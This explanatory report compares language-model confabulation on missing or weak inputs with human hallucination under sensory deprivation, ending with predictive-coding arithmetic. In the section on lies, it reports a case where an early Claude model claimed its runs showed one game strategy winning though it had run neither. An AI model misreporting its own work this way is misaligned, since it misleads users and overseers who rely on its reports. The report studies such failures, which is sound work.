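# Why language models confabulate when their inputs carry little real signal

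## What counts as little signal, and what counts as confabulation

Large language models, many of which now take images and sound as well as text, sometimes describe material they never received, such as a photograph that failed to upload or a web page they could not open. Most researchers call this hallucination, and some call it confabulation. It may get worse as the input carries less signal, much as people who spend long enough in darkness or silence can start to see or hear things that aren't there.

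In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked three commercial models to describe an image and give a final diagnosis. Vohra told them the request had one attachment but attached nothing. When the request mentioned only a "skin mole", Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 declined in all 100 runs. When Vohra added "I am a 65-year-old white man", the same model named melanoma in 94 of 100 runs. The prompt template came from *MIRAGE* (2026), which warns of this outcome when a skin picture fails to upload. It uses the term "mirage" for a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. Across about 11,700 responses, the three models invented a diagnosis in 18% and declined to give one in the other 82%, according to Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*.

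### How a model comes to give an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, then picks one (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text and repeats. The starting text, called the prompt, includes the user's question, any instructions from whoever runs the service, and any files or images, converted into a form the model can process. The prompt often also includes retrieved context, which is text that a search system has fetched for the model to use in its answer.

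A language model can always produce a next token, however little the prompt contains, because its token probabilities always add up to one. Asked about a missing image, it could reply "I don't see an image" or "this looks like melanoma", and each reply is a string of tokens with some probability. In *Just noise in the neurons*, von Csefalvay (2025) concludes that a model hasn't malfunctioned when it makes something up, because it is generating plausible text as it always does. That is true of the sampling step, but training can make one reply far more probable than the other, and Claude's 100 refusals suggest that it had.

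Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. This stage gives the model most of its factual knowledge and most of its prior, which is what it would predict before taking the current input into account. Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes this stage as aligning the assistant's behaviour with a written set of values. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, teaches its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they answer.

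### Confabulation, hallucination, error, lie

Confabulation is specific content that a model presents as fact, or as something it read from the input, with no support in either the input or the model's knowledge. The melanoma diagnosis qualifies because the model reported a finding about one particular mole, which the higher rate of melanoma in older white men does not support. Vohra grants that a sound estimate of prevalence would produce the same pattern as a bias from pretraining, but such an estimate would only support a statement about older white men in general.

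People use the word hallucination for different things, though its wide use is the best argument for keeping it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. In work on summaries it came to cover anything the source did not support, true or not, and later it spread to fluent factual mistakes of every kind. In the paper's example, a model is given a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might not, because it is true. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) also counts logical fallacies as hallucinations. Mike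 Caulfield, who writes about checking sources online, calls the term "nearly worthless" in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes with approval.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

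The word "hallucination" also assumes part of what needs to be shown when the question is whether models resemble perceivers deprived of input. In people, a hallucination is a perception with no corresponding stimulus. Von Csefalvay objects that a model has no perception to go wrong, but the word is a problem whether or not one accepts that objection.

"Confabulation" was originally a clinical term for a false account that fills a gap in memory without intent to deceive. It suits the missing photograph better than "hallucination" does, because it describes filling a gap and makes no claim about perception. People who are not patients can confabulate too. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) collected examples by asking people questions they could not answer and having them answer anyway. One reply about American retirement accounts invented a flat 15% withdrawal tax, using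 correct financial vocabulary. Von Csefalvay thinks "confabulation" is no better than "hallucination", because it implies that the model is either lying or suffering from a cognitive disorder, depending on how one reads it. In an earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication", which doesn't imply a diagnosis and works well as a name for both the act and its rate.

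Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" only for a wrong answer that expresses no doubt and stays wrong under every rewording, instruction and sampling setting the tester tries. If any of those brings out the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. Their rule makes sense for questions of fact but fits the missing photograph badly. When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude declined in all 100 runs. If that change counts as a rewording, we would have to classify the original 94 diagnoses as expressed uncertainty.

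This report uses "confabulated" rather than "wrong", the word von Csefalvay would prefer, because a statement can be wrong but supported by the input, or right but unsupported. A model that repeats a false date from a document has made an error but has not confabulated. If a model diagnoses melanoma from a missing photograph, it has confabulated even if the photograph was of a melanoma. A test that counts wrong answers as confabulations would misclassify both cases.

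A lie contradicts something the speaker believes. Anthropic tests for roughly this with a benchmark called MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure will contradict a belief it stated earlier. Confabulation doesn't require such a belief. The two are usually easy to tell apart, but the same system card describes a borderline case. In a coding session where it couldn't run code, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for a game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", though it had run neither. Anthropic's researchers have a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences, and at that point its output included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". That output is also generated text and could be wrong. If it is accurate, the model represented the claim as invented while making it, which looks a good deal like lying. The claim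 is confabulation either way, because the definition depends on whether a claim has support, not on what the model represents internally.

Abstention means saying that the answer is unknown or the input is missing, without giving an answer. Kim and colleagues group it with hedged guesses ("I am not sure but maybe ...") because both warn the reader. But the warning may not reach everyone who uses the answer. Vohra's models had to fill in a form with separate fields for the diagnosis and the reasoning. In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma replies, Claude acknowledged in the reasoning field that there was no image but still entered melanoma as the diagnosis. A hospital database that stored only the diagnosis field would record a cancer without the warning.

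### Measuring signal in bits

The signal in an input, whether text, sound or image, is the part that narrows down the right answer. Information theory measures it in bits. If a question has four equally likely answers, the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so two well-chosen yes-or-no questions would settle it. A hint that excludes one answer leaves three, and log₂ 3 is about 1.585, so the hint removes about 0.415 bits. A ten-page passage about something else removes nothing, because it leaves all four answers equally likely. A document that names the answer removes the full 2 bits.

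Usually the answers are not equally likely before any input arrives. If one has a probability of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the uncertainty starts at about 1.36 bits (the general formula is −Σ p log₂ p), compared with 2 bits for four equally likely answers. The 0.64-bit difference comes from the prior. A model can produce a sensible guess from the prior alone, so a sensible answer is poor evidence that the input contributed anything.

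An input can also reduce uncertainty by making a wrong answer seem likely, and that should not count as signal. To account for this, Kim and colleagues take the log probability of the correct answer given a reworded question and subtract its log probability given the original question. The hint above raises the probability of the right answer from 1/4 to 1/3, which gives a gain of 0.415 bits, the same figure as before. A misleading hint that cut the probability to 1/8 would score −1 bit. Kim and colleagues used the measure to check that their rewordings added no information, and the gains did centre near zero. When computed from a model's own probabilities, it measures how much the model got out of the input, and a careful human reader might have got more.

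### Five kinds of low-signal input

The simplest kind is a missing input. In 2024 Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, gave ChatGPT a link to one of his own articles and asked for a summary. Willison explains in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* that the site blocks ChatGPT from opening its pages. ChatGPT made up the entire summary.

A scrambled input is present but has lost its structure, like a photograph reduced to static or a page with its words in random order. It can be as large as the original. An off-topic input is intact and readable but about something else, like retrieved context about the wrong company. An insufficient input is on the right subject but doesn't contain enough to determine the answer, like the hint that ruled out one of four options. Sufficient context is retrieved context that contains enough to answer the question.

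The remaining kind of low signal is a question about something the model never learned. Testers call a question closed-book when the model must answer from its training alone, without documents or search. The training data of Claude Mythos 5.1 ends in June 2026, so a closed-book question about a prize from October 2026 can be clear and still give that model almost no information to answer from. This kind of low signal depends on the model, because one with later training data might be able to answer the same question.

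Anthropic uses the term "input hallucination" for inventing or misreporting the contents of files, tool results or earlier messages. This only partly overlaps with these five kinds, because a model can also misreport a file that is complete and legible. Liu and colleagues construct an example in which the retrieved page makes clear that Freedonia is a fictional country with no capital, but the model names a capital anyway. A test of weak inputs therefore needs a run with the full input for comparison.

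### Counting fabrications

The rate that matters is the share of all questions that end in an unsupported answer, and it is a product of two things:

fabrication rate = share of questions answered × share of those answers that are unsupported

In Vohra's test no image existed to support any diagnosis, so the second factor is 100% and the fabrication rate is simply the answer rate. For Claude and the skin mole it was 0% without the patient's description and 94% with it. (A grader who went by the reasoning and ignored the diagnosis field would have put the second figure at 32%.)

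With a weak input the second factor tends to go up, as there is less for an answer to rest on. The first factor need not stay put. Take two imaginary models that behave identically when the input is complete:

| Input | Model that keeps answering | Model that abstains more |
|---|---|---|
| Complete page | 95% × 4% = 3.8% | 95% × 4% = 3.8% |
| Half-legible page | 95% × 40% = 38% | 50% × 10% = 5% |
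| Blank page | 95% × 100% = 95% | 2% × 100% = 2% |

The signal falls by the same amount in both columns. One model fabricates 25 times as often with a blank page as with a complete one. The other fabricates slightly more with a half-legible page than with a complete one, but less with a blank page than with either. The fabrication rate falls whenever the share of questions answered shrinks by a larger factor than the share of those answers that are unsupported grows.

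Published scores do not all use the same denominator. AA-Omniscience, a closed-book benchmark covering 41 topics, grades each reply as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often on it than Claude Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. In *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the related model Claude Fable 5 ranks first for recall of facts but 15th for its "non-hallucination rate", which is based on how often a model answers wrongly when it could have abstained. A model can rank high on one measure and low on the other. Suppose one model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, while another answers 40 correctly and 30 wrongly and abstains on 30. The first model is wrong on fewer of all the questions, 20% against 30%. But of the questions each model fails to answer correctly, the first answers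 all of them wrongly and the second only half. For the reasons given above, "incorrect" is also only a stand-in for "unsupported".

### Three claims to test

The conjecture that low-signal input leads to fabrication contains three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that the same model, asked the same questions, fabricates more often when its input carries less signal. Comparing two levels of signal is enough to test this. The claim could turn out false, since a model might abstain when given a blank page.

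A stronger claim is that every cut in signal adds some fabrication. Testing this requires several levels of signal, and Vohra's results already give some reason to doubt it. The sentence about age and race added, if anything, a little real signal, yet Claude's rate rose from 0% to 94%. Changing "mole" to "lesion" made almost no difference to the information about the picture, yet the rate fell back to 0%. For another patient, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave its most common diagnosis in 62% of runs before the same change of noun and 65% after. Vohra picked these cases because they had the largest effect, so they show that jumps happen but not how common they are.

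The strongest claim, about mechanism, is that the model fabricates by the same process as a person cut off from sight or sound, whose brain supplies what the senses do not. A matching curve would not establish this, because a model trained to answer every question could produce the 95% in the table with nothing inside it that resembles perception. A model that did fill gaps as a deprived brain does could also keep its fabrication rate near zero if it were trained well to abstain. Testing the claim requires examining what the fabrications contain and measuring inside the model whether its prior gains weight as the input weakens.

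## What people perceive when structured input is withheld

People who go long enough without patterned sight or sound often report things that are not there, but how many do so depends on what replaces the pattern. Darkness and silence provide no input. An even glow or a steady hum provides uniform input, which can be strong but never varies. Static on a screen or the hiss of an untuned radio provides random noise, which varies constantly but has no structure. In all three cases, the signal about the person's surroundings is close to zero bits. But the amount of stimulation reaching the eyes and ears differs greatly, so the usual label, "sensory deprivation", fits only darkness and silence.

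### Days of even light at McGill

The best-known experiments used uniform input. In 1954 Bexton, Heron and Scott, of McGill University in Montreal, reported paying 22 male students to lie on a bed and do nothing. Frosted goggles let in light but no shapes, cardboard cuffs reaching past the fingertips limited touch, and a fan's noise masked other sounds. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, one student saw a small rocket ship fire at him and felt the pellets hit his arm. Students also saw squirrels and little yellow men, and two felt as if they had two bodies lying side by side on the bed.

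Most of what the volunteers saw was plainer than that. Doane (1955), in *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation*, ran a near copy of the experiment with 13 more students and reviewed the records of 29 earlier ones. Nine of the 13 saw something while awake. Their first reports came after 30.6 hours on average, but one came after half an hour and another after 55. Of the earlier 29, 18 could say when their images began, which was after 33 hours on average. Another 7 were unsure of the time or of whether they had been awake, and 4 were confident they had seen nothing.

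Doane sorted the images into four levels. The simplest were patches of light, streaks and thin lines, followed by repeating patterns like wallpaper, then single objects such as animals or ships, and finally whole scenes with landscapes or groups of people. Volunteers who saw complex images had usually seen simple ones earlier. Ten of the 18 volunteers with known starting times saw complex images, and some of the others might have if they had stayed longer. Volunteers had little control over what they saw. When the experimenter suggested a bottle of beer, one man saw an empty bottle, upside down.

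People in the cubicle were isolated and also had a featureless view, so Doane tried to separate the two effects. Four people wore the translucent mask but walked about, talked and listened to the radio. Two of them hallucinated, and one of the two first did so on a walk outdoors. A featureless view can therefore cause hallucinations without silence or solitude, though four people are too few to show how often.

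### How much of it was expectation

The McGill volunteers knew they were in an unusual experiment, and nobody asked a comparison group what it saw. Orne and Scheibe (1964) suspected that the way such a study was presented could produce some of its results. They had 20 male students sit, one at a time, in an ordinary lit room for four hours. Ten first met an experimenter in a white coat, gave a medical history, signed a release form and saw a tray of emergency supplies and a panic button. The other ten were told they were a control group and got none of this. The first ten reported more of the classic effects, such as walls that seemed to waver, and did worse on several tests.

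These students could see and hear normally, so expectation and the wish to oblige must have produced the difference. A wavering wall is much less elaborate than a landscape with people in it, though, and we can't tell from this experiment what share of the McGill reports had the same origin. Mind Hacks' *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) describes a later study in which people spent 15 minutes in a deprivation chamber, still with a panic button. Both groups reported more hallucinations after the chamber, and people who already tended to hallucinate in daily life had far more perceptual distortion.

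Myers and Murphy, two psychologists working for the US Army, measured the effect of expectation in *Reported Visual Sensation During Brief Exposure to Reduced Sensory Input* (1960). They had 80 trainees put on opaque goggles, lie on a bed for ten minutes and then describe whatever they saw. They told half of the men that seeing things in the dark is normal, and the other half that only psychiatric patients report it. The encouraged men reported about 15.9 sensations each. The discouraged men still reported 7.7 each, even though they had a good reason to keep quiet. Myers and Murphy could not tell whether the instructions changed what the men saw or only what they were willing to mention.

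In a later, larger comparison, *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966) kept soldiers in dark, soundproof cubicles for up to four days while other volunteers, chosen at random, lived normally on the base. After two or three days, 35 isolated men and 37 controls each spent half an hour in the dark describing what they saw. The two groups reported images about equally often, and the images were about equally complex (1.73 against 1.64 on a scale from 0 to 4). The two men who reported the most sensations, 83 and 98, were both controls. In a questionnaire afterwards, the isolated men recalled far more images from the experiment as a whole, but they had also spent far more of it in the dark.

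The soldiers lay in darkness instead of the even light used at McGill, so this was not a repeat of that experiment, but it does cast doubt on the idea that images need days of deprivation to build up. Myers and Murphy had suggested that people normally ignore faint visual sensations and notice them only when there is little else to attend to. If so, part of the 30-hour delay at McGill may be the time people took to notice and mention these sensations. Drowsiness may also matter. In a side study, waiting half an hour in the dark changed how complex the reports were, but not if the men did mental arithmetic near the end of the wait.

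Expectation does not explain everything the soldiers reported, either. Myers and colleagues gave 120 other men half an hour in a cubicle and asked them to predict the effects of four days of isolation in 23 areas, from dreams to restlessness. The men were right about 5 areas and completely wrong about 8. Soldiers who were only acting out their idea of isolation would have reported different effects.

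### Minutes of even light, and of flicker

Current experiments with even light take minutes, whereas the McGill experiments took days. The featureless view is called a Ganzfeld, German for "whole field". Experimenters usually create it by taping halves of ping-pong balls over a person's open eyes and shining a lamp on them. In *Visual hallucinations induced by Ganzflicker and Ganzfeld differ in frequency* (2024), Shenyan, Lisi and colleagues gave 30 people 25 minutes of this and, in a separate session, 15 minutes in front of a screen that flickered between red and black ten times a second. Participants pressed one button when an image appeared and another when it faded, briefly described it, and drew it later.

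Flicker produced simple images, such as lines, circles and tunnels, at almost six times the rate of the Ganzfeld. Complex images, such as dogs, flowers and faces, came at about the same rate in both, so they made up roughly 8% of all images under flicker and 20% in the Ganzfeld. Reports of simple images also peaked sooner under flicker, after about a minute and a half, compared with four and a half minutes in the Ganzfeld. Reports of complex images peaked after about four and a half minutes of flicker and 14 minutes of Ganzfeld.

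People who saw a lot under flicker tended to see a lot in the Ganzfeld (a rank correlation of 0.55), which suggests that the two share some causes. Shenyan and colleagues attribute the simple images to an excitable visual cortex, which flicker stimulates more strongly, and the complex ones to influences from higher in the brain that depend less on what reaches the eye. They told everyone beforehand what kinds of image might appear, to make reports consistent. Given the army experiments, their rates may not match what unprompted people would report. The comparison between flicker and Ganzfeld is safer, because each person did both after the same briefing. Oddly, the scoring counted answers such as "unsure" and "don't know" as simple images.

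A uniform field can also make people see less than is there. In *The Multifaceted Ganzfeld at the Crossroad Between Visual Perception and Consciousness*, Pistolas, Quétard and colleagues (2025) gave people a dial to turn up when they perceived something that wasn't there and down when the colour of the field seemed to fade. The field may appear to dim gradually, go black or turn a blank pale grey, even though the light is still on. During these fadings, participants' eyes moved less and their brains produced more alpha waves, a rhythm that often goes with reduced attention to the outside world.

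### Listening for a song in noise

The standard test of what people hear when structured input is withheld uses Bing Crosby's "White Christmas", and its first version included no noise. Barber and Calverley (1964) told 78 secretarial students to close their eyes and hear the song, then asked what they had experienced. About half said they had heard it clearly, and around 5% also believed that a record had been playing. These figures are hard to interpret because a student who imagined the song vividly had done what the experimenters asked.

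Merckelbach and van de Ven (2001) added white noise and asked 44 undergraduates to press a button whenever they believed they heard the song, according to Improbable Research's *White Christmas, white noise* (2009). The song never played, but 14 of them (32%) pressed at least once. These students scored higher on a questionnaire about fantasy proneness, which predicted pressing better than a questionnaire about hallucinations did. Merckelbach and van de Ven therefore suspected that some of them just tended to endorse odd things. Another possibility is that some students pressed on little evidence, since someone listening for a faint song has to decide how much is enough, and a low threshold will produce an occasional press without any experience of music.

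Expectation might make people hear a word or a tune in noise. Gawęda and Moritz (2019), in *The role of expectancies and emotional load in false auditory perceptions*, tested this with 33 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 33 healthy people. Each listened for words in background noise on 180 trials, 72 of which contained no word. Sometimes they read the word first, and sometimes they watched a video of a man mouthing it. These cues made the patients hear absent words more often, but didn't change how often the healthy group did. The video also helped both groups detect words that were really there. A strong expectation therefore doesn't automatically make healthy people hear things that aren't there, at least when the task is to pick out single words.

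### Darkness, even light and noise compared

Uniform light seems to produce more hallucinations than darkness, although the direct evidence is thin. Doane kept two of the 13 students in total darkness until near the end of their stay. Both reported hallucinations almost as soon as a translucent mask replaced the opaque one. Five others went into darkness when they were already hallucinating in the light. Their images became more vivid for a few minutes, but within two hours they had vanished in three cases and greatly diminished in the other two. Samson (1966) reviewed the work up to then and found that most of the evidence suggested strong unpatterned stimulation had more drastic effects than complete deprivation, except under radical methods such as immersing people in water.

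However, darkness also often causes hallucinations. When Merabet and colleagues (2004) blindfolded 13 healthy people for 96 hours, 10 had visual hallucinations, some simple and some as elaborate as faces and landscapes. That share is slightly higher than Doane's nine out of 13. Uniform light may prolong the images without causing them in more people.

Nobody seems to have cleanly compared random noise with the other two conditions. *The Effect of Visual Stimulation on Hallucinations and Other Mental Experiences* (*American Journal of Psychiatry*, 1960) reported that random visual stimulation did not protect people from the effects of deprivation, and concluded that the brain needs meaningful contact with the world more than it needs a quantity of sensation. The "White Christmas" figure of 32% can't be compared with the others because it counts only reports of one particular song. Modern Ganzfeld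 studies often mix the conditions. Shenyan and colleagues, for instance, played brown noise (a low rushing sound) through headphones in both sessions, so participants were exposed to random sound along with either uniform or flickering light.

Flicker produces more simple hallucinated images than even light, and even light probably produces more than darkness. All three carry about zero signal, but the amount of stimulation rises from darkness to even light to flicker. A rule that less signal means more hallucination therefore cannot explain the differences.

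### Losing sight

Eye disease removes visual signal for months or years outside the laboratory, where patients have no experimenter to please. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who have lost some or all of their sight see things that are not there. *Compensatory hallucinogenesis across three neuropsychiatric disorders* (Vin, Galbraith and colleagues, 2026) reports a prevalence of 10% to 38% among people with vision loss, depending on the disorder and on how doctors diagnose the syndrome. Some patients also keep quiet about what they see. The images can begin within hours or days of a sudden loss, but they often take more than a year to appear when sight fades gradually.

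As at McGill, people with poor sight who hallucinate often see geometric patterns first and animals, faces, buildings or scenery later. An image usually lasts seconds or minutes and looks sharper than the blurred real objects around it. If surgeons can restore sight, for example by removing a cataract, the hallucinations typically stop. This is good evidence that the missing input causes them, but it can't be the whole cause, since most people with poor sight never have them. Rates are very different for other senses. Doane cites a tally of 1,576 amputations in which nearly 93% of patients still felt the missing limb.

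Charles Bonnet images tend to go away when people close their eyes, so degraded input is more likely to produce them than no input, perhaps because the brain can then tell that there is nothing to see. The McGill volunteers first saw their images with their eyes closed, but they were still getting degraded input, because they lay under a lamp that never went off and eyelids let through a good deal of diffuse light.

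### False statements without a known false percept

Someone who sees a flower in a uniform glow and knows it isn't there has a false percept but makes no false claim. Two neurological conditions come closer to confabulation, because patients with them make false claims and believe them.

Korsakoff's syndrome is caused by a severe lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), most often after years of heavy drinking. It damages structures deep in the brain and leaves people unable to form lasting new memories. Some patients who have not left the ward describe a day at work when asked what they did yesterday. Such stories often draw on real memories but place them at the wrong time. Kopelman (1987), in *Two Types of Confabulation*, distinguished stories like these, when patients tell them unprompted, from the small intrusions and distortions that appear when someone tests their memory. Healthy people also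 made these smaller errors when they recalled a story after a long delay. Kopelman thought the smaller errors were a normal response to a weak memory, and that unprompted confabulation also required damage to the frontal lobes. This fits the fact that many people with severe amnesia don't confabulate and instead say they can't remember.

In Anton's syndrome, damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain, usually from a stroke, leaves a person blind but unaware of it. Patients describe the doctor's clothes or the view from the window incorrectly, and they walk into furniture. When someone points out a mistake, they may blame poor lighting. In 1899, the neurologist Gabriel Anton described a seamstress in her fifties who noticed that she had trouble finding words but was unaware that she could not see.

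It is unclear whether patients with Anton's syndrome experience anything visual. They may mistake mental images for sight, or the parts of the brain that produce speech may get no signal that vision has failed, so that the patient describes a scene without any visual experience, real or imagined. Of the human conditions covered here, Anton's syndrome looks most like a model's description of a photograph that nobody attached, since the input is missing, the speaker doesn't register that, and a plausible description comes out anyway. But the syndrome results from a brain injury, and a healthy person in a dark room would know that it is dark.

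### Who perceives nothing, and who is fooled

Even after days without pattern, some people perceive nothing at all:

| Setting | People who reported nothing |
|---|---|
| Even light at McGill, up to six days | 8 of 42 (19%) |
| Half an hour in the dark, soldiers | 16 of 72 (22%) |
| Blindfold, four days | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| White noise, listening for one song | 30 of 44 (68%) |
| Loss of sight | 62–90% |

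The first three figures are less comparable than their closeness suggests. The army study counted any glimmer, and the McGill figure includes one of the students whom Doane kept in darkness, who saw images once light came through the mask. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone hallucinates if the deprivation lasts long enough. In the army study most men saw something within half an hour, and two or three days of isolation beforehand didn't make the rest see anything.

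Far fewer people believe that what they perceive is real. None of Myers and Murphy's 80 trainees did, and Merabet and colleagues' blindfolded volunteers knew that their visions were unreal. Patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome typically know this too, although about a third find the images distressing. Shenyan and colleagues' study isn't evidence either way, because the researchers told participants in advance that they would be aware that nothing was there. The exceptions come mostly from long isolation. Some of the soldiers who spent days in the cubicles were convinced that someone had flashed pictures on the walls, and others thought that a person was hiding in the room. Myers and colleagues don't report how many soldiers believed these things. These men had also lost track of time and often could not tell whether they were awake.

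## What predictive coding predicts when the input weakens

Predictive coding, an influential theory of perception, tries to explain where percepts come from during sensory deprivation and why a few people believe them when most do not. Its central idea is simple enough to work through with numbers.

Predictive coding builds on an idea from Hermann von Helmholtz, a nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, who held that the brain unconsciously infers the causes of its sensations. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (Sterzer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the modern version as a loop. Higher areas of the brain send lower areas predictions of their input. Lower areas compare these with the actual input and send back the difference, called the prediction error. The higher areas then revise their guess about the causes, which produces new predictions. When a prediction is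 right, there is little error to send, which fits brain recordings in which expected sights evoke weaker responses than unexpected ones.

A glimpse through fog should change the brain's guess less than a clear view does, so the brain has to weight each prediction error by its precision. Precision is the reliability given to a prior or an input, equal to one divided by the variance. Sterzer and colleagues think that dopamine and acetylcholine help signal precision. If so, a disturbance in either could change what someone perceives even when their eyes and ears work normally.

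### Combining a prior with an input

If the prior and the input both follow bell curves, two formulas give the result:

new estimate = prior mean + [input precision ÷ (prior precision + input precision)] × (input − prior mean)

new precision = prior precision + input precision

Suppose someone in a dark room expects a voice from straight ahead, at 0 degrees, with a precision of 1. The sound seems to come from 10 degrees to the right, so the prediction error is 10 degrees. If the sound is clear, with a precision of 4, the error gets a weight of 4/5, or 0.8, and the new estimate is 8 degrees with a variance of 0.2. If the sound is muffled, with a precision of 0.25, the weight is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, and the estimate is 2 degrees with a variance of 0.8. With no usable sound, the estimate stays at the prior of 0 degrees, with a variance of 1.

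As the input weakens, the estimate moves towards what the listener expected, which looks like filling a gap. But the variance of the estimate also grows, so a listener who gets the precisions right becomes less sure. A confident false perception therefore requires some fault besides weak input.

One such fault is to give the prior more precision than it deserves. If the listener raises it from 1 to 10, the muffled sound moves the estimate by only 0.24 degrees and the variance falls to about 0.1. The listener is now almost certain that the voice is straight ahead, having hardly used the sound. The opposite mistake is to treat the muffled sound as a clear one. The last column of this table gives the average squared error each listener would really make over many trials, if voices do vary around straight ahead with a variance of 1:

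| Listener | Estimate | Variance the listener assumes | Actual average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sound | 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Muffled sound | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No usable sound | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Muffled sound, prior overrated | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Muffled sound, input overrated | 8 | 0.2 | 2.6 |

Giving too much weight to the prior barely hurts accuracy (0.95 against 0.8), but it makes the listener's confidence wrong by a factor of about ten. Giving too much weight to the input is worse than ignoring the sound.

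A prior with too much precision can go unnoticed when the input is good. With an input precision of 400, raising the prior precision from 1 to 10 only moves the estimate from 9.98 to 9.76 degrees. The simulations in *Hallucinations both in and out of context* similarly suggest that an already distorted internal model of the world may cause no false inferences until the precision of the senses drops.

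So far the listener has known that there was a voice. A listener who doesn't know this can decide by adding up evidence as log-odds, as in the model from *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* (Buck, Iigaya and Horga, 2025). Suppose someone in a subway station thinks there is a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) that a friend will call their name. A noise that is equally likely with or without a call leaves those odds unchanged, so the sensible answer is still that no one called.

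For a person with good hearing in a quiet room, silence is strong evidence that nobody called. Noise, however, can hide a call or resemble one by chance. *Dynamic predictive templates in perception* attributes false alarms to the combination of an expected signal and a noisy input whose features happen to match it.

### What listeners do as speech degrades

People without a diagnosis behave roughly as the formulas predict. In *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) played 92 adults words converted into bands of modulated noise, at five levels of clarity. In half of the sounds, the researchers also swapped the high and low frequencies, which made the words impossible to understand. At the four lower levels, listeners were biased towards answering that there was no word, and this bias shrank as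 clarity rose.

This caution may come partly from the task, since anyone who answered yes then had to type the word. The result still counts against the idea that people automatically hear more in a sound as it gets less clear. Participants who reported more odd perceptions in daily life were less cautious, but by about the same amount at every level of clarity. They were also worse at telling real words from scrambled ones, especially when the sound was clearest.

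### Overprecise priors

The best-known evidence for overprecise priors comes from conditioned hallucinations, in which an experimenter pairs two stimuli until one makes people perceive the other. Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, showed 59 people a checkerboard and asked each time whether a tone had sounded in the accompanying white noise. A barely detectable tone usually came with the checkerboard in the early trials, but over 360 trials it was increasingly replaced by a fainter tone or none at all. Participants held the response button down longer when they were more confident.

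Some participants heard voices every day and had a psychotic illness, some heard voices but had no diagnosis, some had a psychotic illness but heard no voices, and some had neither. All four groups reported hearing tones that had not been played. The people who heard voices reported these tones more often and with more confidence, whether or not they were ill. They differed from the others only when the tone was absent or so faint that people would normally detect it only a quarter of the time. This pattern would be expected if they had an overprecise prior, because a louder tone would outweigh it.

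Powers and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model to each person's answers to estimate how heavily that person weighted expectation against the sound. The weight on expectation was higher in people who heard voices. In brain scans, areas that respond to tones were more active when people reported a tone that had not been played than when they correctly said there was none, which suggests that they really heard something. *Hallucinations and Strong Priors* (Corlett, Horga and colleagues, 2018), a review that Powers co-wrote, cites work from several laboratories in which overly precise priors produced hallucinations in healthy people.

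The effect is unreliable, however. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (Fry, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes one early study in which a tone never evoked the colour that experimenters had paired with it, and a later one in which up to 95% of participants had at least one conditioned hallucination. Confident false percepts also don't always come from the expectation that the experimenter supplies. *Expectation Cues and False Percepts Generate Stimulus-Specific Activity in Distinct Layers* reports an online experiment with 100 people, in which those with more confident false percepts also had more hallucinations in daily life, but the validity of the cue did not affect confidence. Only 22 of the 100 had worked out what the cue meant.

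### Weak priors and overrated input

Adams, Stephan and colleagues (2013) offer a rival, nearly opposite account in *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis*. They trace hallucinations and several other symptoms to errors in how the brain encodes precision. In the version that Sterzer and colleagues treat as standard, the prior has too little precision, the senses too much, or both. The estimate depends only on the ratio of the two precisions, so either error pulls it towards the input, as in the last row of the table. A person might then hear faint inner speech, which the brain would normally predict and discount, as someone else's voice.

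Evidence for this account includes the hollow-mask illusion, in which most people see the inside of a mask as a face that sticks out. The usual explanation is a strong prior for convex faces. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* notes that people with schizophrenia are less prone to the illusion, which suggests that their priors are weaker. But a weak prior alone cannot explain images seen in darkness. The brain also needs a signal to overrate, such as inner speech or stray activity in the visual system.

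Both accounts may be partly right, because the brain has priors at many levels. Sterzer and colleagues suggest that a strong prior for speech could turn noisy activity in the auditory cortex into words, while a separate failure to predict one's own inner speech makes the words seem to come from someone else. One fault could also lead to the other. In the simulations of *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, an agent unable to turn down its own sensations could move only if it held its higher-level beliefs with excessive precision.

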